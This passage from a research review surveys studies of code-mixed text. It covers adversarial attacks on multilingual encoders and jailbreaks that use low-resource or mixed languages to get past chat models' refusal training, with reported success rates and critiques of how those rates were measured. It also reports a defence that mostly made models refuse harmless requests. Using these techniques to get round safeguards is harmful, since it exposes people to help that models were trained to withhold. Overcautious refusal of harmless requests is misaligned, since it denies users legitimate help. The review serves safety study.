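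Word swaps did more harm than phrase swaps here, whereas in Tan and Joty's main results the phrase-level Bumblebee was stronger than the word-level PolyGloss. This is probably because Birshert and Artemova translated each word without its context and did not filter out wrong meanings. Tan and Joty's PolyGloss was also stronger than Bumblebee when unfiltered. On the thirteen-language set, XLM-R large scored 6.06% against unfiltered PolyGloss and 11.31% against Bumblebee. The two papers therefore agree once the filter is taken into account, and some of the extra harm from word swaps may come from mistranslation.

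Their defence uses mixed sentences at an earlier stage than CAT. They replaced about half of the words in the English training sentences, one language at a time, which gave 29,304 mixed sentences. They then trained the encoder to predict hidden words in these sentences before training it on the task itself with unmixed sentences. The defence roughly doubled the share of fully correct parses under attack for the models trained only on English, and raised it by about 15% for the models trained on all seven languages.

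Those are relative gains on very low scores. Doubling 5% gives 10%, and a 15% relative gain raises 14% to about 16%. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the defence keeps performance comparable to that on unmixed text. For the models trained on all the languages, the defence had almost no effect on the unaltered test set.

The gains may have been small partly because the models never saw a mixed sentence together with its correct parse, whereas CAT trains on labelled mixed examples. The order of training may also matter. CAT trains on mixed and unmixed examples together, but *IndoRobusta* (2023), a study of Indonesian mixed with other languages, found that training on mixed examples alone, or in two steps, improved results on mixed text more than training on both together.

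### Later training on mixed text

More recent studies of comprehension have mostly used larger generative models and measured average performance, without searching for the worst case. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced nouns in English test questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. The accuracy of Meta's open model Llama 8B fell from 59% to between 48% and 52%. Fine-tuning it to write mixed sentences, using about 14,600 examples, recovered 3 to 4 points, less than half of the loss. Telling a model that the text was mixed had unpredictable effects. For English with Chinese nouns, this raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen 72B from 65% to 72% but lowered that of Llama 70B from 67% to 50%.

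Mixed training data may also help with ordinary text. Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-2B on 200,000 reading questions in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. In one version of the data each question was in a single language, and in the other the language changed from sentence to sentence. On unmixed reading comprehension, the model scored 78.1% after training on the mixed version and 73.5% after training on the unmixed one. Like translate-train-n, this comparison holds the languages and the amount of data constant. However, the unmixed data was arranged one language after another, and if the model trained in that order, this could explain some of the gap. The gains were also smaller and less consistent with a Qwen model.

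Mixing does not seem to help a model use facts from one language in another. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) swapped words between English and Arabic in up to 60% of the eligible pretraining documents, replacing up to half of the words. Documents containing the test facts were left unmixed, and no amount of mixing in the other documents made those facts available in the other language.

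The best evidence on natural text comes from Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging*. They trained XLM-R further on unlabelled mixed text, scaled the resulting change in its weights, added it back to the original model, and fine-tuned this merged model on real social media posts. On posts mixing Hindi and English, F1 rose by 2 to 3 points over plain fine-tuning, for example from 0.62 to 0.65 on one sentiment test and from 0.71 to 0.73 for hate speech. On one Spanish and English test it rose from 0.39 to 0.56, but adding weights from English sentiment training instead gave the same score, so that gain was not due to mixed text. Merged models trained on Hindi and English also reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68 on English mixed with Tamil or Malayalam, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for plain fine-tuning.

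## Low-resource and mixed languages as jailbreaks, 2023 to 2026

Attacks on the encoders of 2021 could only make them choose wrong labels or answers. Chat models can also give harmful help, so after pretraining, developers train them to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to withhold. Research on this kind of safety has centred on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention.

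A model that misreads a request may fail to refuse it, but its reply is then usually useless to the person asking. Interpreting a mixed-language jailbreak test therefore requires knowing how well the model understands mixed-language text.

### How well chat models read mixed text

Large chat models understand simple mixtures of languages fairly well. Mohamed and colleagues tested Llama 8B and seven other open models on reading comprehension, general knowledge and XNLI. Replacing English nouns lowered Llama 70B's average accuracy over the three tests from 70% to 66% or 67%, depending on the embedded language, and Qwen 72B's from 69% to 65% or 66%. Replacing about a fifth of the words at random lowered these two models' accuracy no more than replacing nouns did. Adding more languages had little further effect. Qwen 72B's score on general knowledge fell from 77% to 74% with two embedded languages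 and to 73% with four.

Adding English words to text in another language often improved accuracy. When Arabic questions contained English nouns, accuracy rose from 35% to 48% for Mistral 7B and from 61% to 66% for Llama 70B. The effect of mixing therefore depends heavily on which language the borrowed words come from.

These are average losses. The worst case for these models remains unknown because Mohamed and colleagues did not search for the most damaging mixture, and it was such a search that brought XLM-R large down to 8% in 2021. Longer answers may also suffer more than multiple-choice ones. In *Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation*, Yadav (2026) measured a fall of about 11% in the quality of nine models' answers when the prompts mixed Hindi and English.

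### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, the best-known early jailbreak study of this kind, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests without mixing languages. They used Google Translate to put 520 requests from AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the replies back. Human annotators labelled each reply as an answer, a refusal or unclear. To count as an answer, a reply had to stay on topic and either encourage the harmful aim or give at least one usable step towards it. The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind for English and eight of the twelve languages.

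| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Thai | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 |
| Hindi | 6.54 | 91.92 | 1.54 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 |
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |

The study's headline figure of 79% is higher than any of these because it counts every request that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages, the first four in the table. This gives an attacker four tries at each request. Counted the same way, the figure is 22% for languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Thai, and 11% for those with the most, such as Italian.

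Even a single try in Zulu worked about as often as the most popular English jailbreak prompt of the time, which got answers to 56% of the requests. But the answers to the English prompt were more detailed, and Yong and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 writes better in English.

They attribute the results to mismatched generalization, a term from a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei and colleagues for when a model's abilities generalize to inputs where its safety training does not. GPT-4 learned enough Zulu in pretraining to understand and answer a request, but its safety training was probably mostly in English, and the refusals did not carry over. On this account, jailbreaks should work best in languages that a model knows moderately well, because its refusals are likely to carry over to languages it knows very well, and it cannot give useful answers in languages it barely knows.

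GPT-4 seemed to barely know Hmong and Guarani. Instead of answering, it often named the language or translated the request into English. In other replies, it repeated phrases, made no sense or misread the request. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether Google's translations or GPT-4 caused these failures.

GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong, so its low jailbreak rate in that language does not mean that it recognised the harm. Excluding unclear replies, it answered 86% of the requests in Hmong, compared with 76% in Zulu and just under half in Scots Gaelic and Guarani. A jailbreak rate depends on both how often a model refuses and how often it can produce a usable answer, so a low rate can come from weakness in the language.

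### Up to ten languages in one request

Requests that mix languages are harder for a model to understand. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) started from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English with human translations into nine other languages. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, combined the ten versions of each request into one sentence. These sentences contained about eight languages on average, and about a fifth of the words were English. GPT-4o also judged the replies, and its judgements closely matched those of one of the researchers on a sample of 120. The table gives the jailbreak rate in per cent.

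| Model | English | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43 | 16.57 | 19.01 | 29.52 |
| GPT-4o | 13.65 | 19.37 | 21.02 | 26.03 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 | 13.40 | 8.89 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28 | 22.47 | 28.59 | 33.63 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45 | 30.15 | 41.11 | 46.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13 | 27.35 | 37.17 | 43.17 |

The mixture raised the number of successful requests from 43 to 82 for GPT-4o and from 4 to 10 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The abstract reports 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, but that figure does not match the results for these six models, whose average success rate more than doubles, from 14.2% to 30.4%.

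Most of this increase occurs without mixing. The six models average 26.0% in Javanese alone, a low-resource language, and the mixture adds only about 4 points. Claude 3 Sonnet did worse in Korean and in Javanese than in the mixture. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it on these requests, because most of MultiJail comes from a dataset that Anthropic published. This could explain its very low rate in English, and perhaps in the mixture, which keeps some English words, but they did not test this explanation.

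The English jailbreak rates may be too high. The judge found refusal phrases in 99.18% of GPT-4o's English replies and still counted 13.65% as jailbreaks, so nearly all of those jailbreaks must have included a refusal. A reply can begin by refusing and then give harmful details, which is why Yoo and colleagues scored refusal and harmfulness separately. But such a reply is a much weaker failure than full compliance, which Yong and colleagues found in under 1% of GPT-4's English replies.

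GPT-4o's refusal rate fell by 45 points in the mixture, but its jailbreak rate rose by only 12 points, so many of the missing refusals became confused or irrelevant replies. The judge rated 67% of its replies to the mixture as relevant, compared with 89% in English. GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless general knowledge questions also fell, from 89.4% in English to 70.9% when they were mixed in the same way. This was a much larger drop than Mohamed and colleagues found with simpler mixtures and other models.

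Tests that sort replies only into safe and unsafe count these confused replies as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a test of Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, on harmful mixed-language requests. The model refused only 66% of the requests and gave confused replies to around 30%, but a test with only those two categories would rate it 96% safe.

Yoo and colleagues also varied the languages, testing nearly 161,000 mixed requests on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Jailbreak rates rose with the number of languages, and low-resource languages raised them most. Even mixtures of two languages jailbroke the models more often than requests in one. Adding languages had also strengthened Bumblebee, but Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o write the mixtures without feedback from the model under attack, so their experiment is closer to the random baseline of 2021. A 2026 paper, by contrast, applies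 word-by-word search to refusals.

Neither Yong and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues cite Tan and Joty, though the latter cite the Bollywood dataset by Khanuja and colleagues. Mohamed and colleagues cite Tan and Joty as an example of research on encoders. The first work on multilingual jailbreaks thus seems to have developed separately from the attacks of 2021.

### Mixtures of one language with English

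*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) used mixtures closer to what bilinguals write. Each mixture combined English with one of ten other languages, which served as the matrix language and supplied about 60% of the text. On 814 harmful questions, mixing raised the average jailbreak rate from 9% to 68% for Microsoft's phi-4B, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B.

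These increases are far larger than those in Yoo and colleagues' table, even though the mixtures are simpler. Banerjee and colleagues compared the mixtures only with English, so some of the effect may come from the other language rather than from mixing. Asking the same questions entirely in Hindi or Bengali would have separated the two effects.

To find out why refusals failed, they estimated how much each word of a question contributed to the model's output. In one example, the English word "destruction" scored 0.92 out of 1, while its Hindi counterpart *nuksan* scored 0.33 in the mixed version. They conclude that mixing makes the model give less weight to the words that signal harm.

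Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. When they translated only the most toxic word of each English question into Bengali, Mistral's jailbreak rate was 28%, compared with 64% for the full mixture. With the two most toxic words in Bengali, it was 18%, about the same as in English. When they translated milder words instead, the jailbreak rate averaged about 65% over the ten languages, not far below the 72% for full mixtures. The language of the surrounding words therefore seems to affect refusals more than the language of the toxic ones. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that translating the toxic words could help keep a model safe, but they started from English questions, so they did not show that this would protect a model from questions that are already mixed.

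### Spoken requests and a defence

*SpeechJBB* offers a better comparison because it includes each language on its own. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) turned 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in mixtures of every pair, and played them to nine models that accept audio. Mixing with English barely changed the average jailbreak rate, which was 16.39% for requests in one language and 17.01% for mixtures with English. For mixtures of two other languages, it was 20.92%. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2.72% in one language to 7.92% in these mixtures, and the rate for GPT-4o rose from 6.80% to 16.83%.

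Part of this rise may not be due to mixing. The single-language average includes English, in which the models usually had their lowest jailbreak rates, while mixtures of two other languages contain no English. A fairer baseline would exclude the English requests and be somewhat higher than 16.39%.

Misunderstanding does not explain the rise. Ceccatelli and colleagues also tested 100 similar but harmless requests. The models complied with 70.9% of these in one language but 55.7% in mixtures of two languages other than English. If confusion were the only effect of mixing, the jailbreak rate would have fallen too.

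The rate did fall for one model, SALMoNN, from 24.80% in one language to 10.67% in mixtures without English. This is weak evidence that SALMoNN is safer with mixed speech, because the model refused 62% of the harmless requests even in a single language and solved only 2% of a set of spoken mathematics problems.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried defending the models by instructing them to work out the request in clear English and check its intent before replying. Averaged over all the single languages and mixtures, this lowered the jailbreak rate from 48.3% to 21.8% for Mistral's Voxtral and from 29.2% to 7.7% for Google's Gemma 4. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 11.1% to 9.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 11% to 89%. SALMoNN's jailbreak rate rose by 13 points. The instruction mostly made models more cautious and did little to help them tell harmful requests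 from harmless ones. The researchers recommend safety training on mixed speech, which would be the closest equivalent of CAT for refusals, but did not try it.

### Models that fail most in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found many exceptions to the pattern of models being less safe in languages other than English. Every model should show that pattern if refusals are strongest in English because safety training is mostly in English. The study gave MultiJail's requests in ten languages, without mixing them, to closed models from five developers. It tested 61 configurations, each pairing a model with settings for how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration answered every request ten times, for a total of 1.9 million replies.

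Jailbreak rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, and 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest rate in English. These include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The 22 configurations cover fewer than 22 models, because some models were tested with several settings. But the pattern also occurred with DeepSeek and some Claude configurations, and again on a second set of requests. OpenAI's models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as mismatched generalization predicts.

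Only about 2% of Grok's replies showed incomprehension, so that cannot explain its results. Zhang and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

To separate possible causes, they borrowed a statistical model from educational testing, which treats each configuration as a test-taker and each request as a question:

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

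The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter θ_j is the general safety of configuration j, and δ_jL is how much that safety changes in language L. The parameter β_i is the difficulty of refusing request i in English, γ_L is the difficulty that language L adds to all requests, and τ_iL is any further difficulty of request i in language L. The parameter α_i measures how sharply request i separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

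Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values. Some well-translated requests also had high values, and native speakers judged that 12 of the 30 they examined referred to something culturally foreign or sounded less threatening in their language. An automated check rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. Answering one of those is not a safety failure, so the rates in Yoo and colleagues' study are also harder to interpret.

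The newest systems Zhang and colleagues tested include Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. All are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

### Prompts that people wrote themselves

All these studies used synthetic mixed requests. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead worked with university students in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, many of whom mix English with local languages every day. The students tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures, and 524 people submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. About 2% of their code-mixed prompts got past a filter that caught the English version.

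This is far below the increases in most of the text studies, but the organisers had encouraged the students to write prompts that sound harmless but lead to a harmful picture. Many such prompts would contain nothing for a text filter to catch, even in English. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how often openly harmful mixed-language requests would get through.
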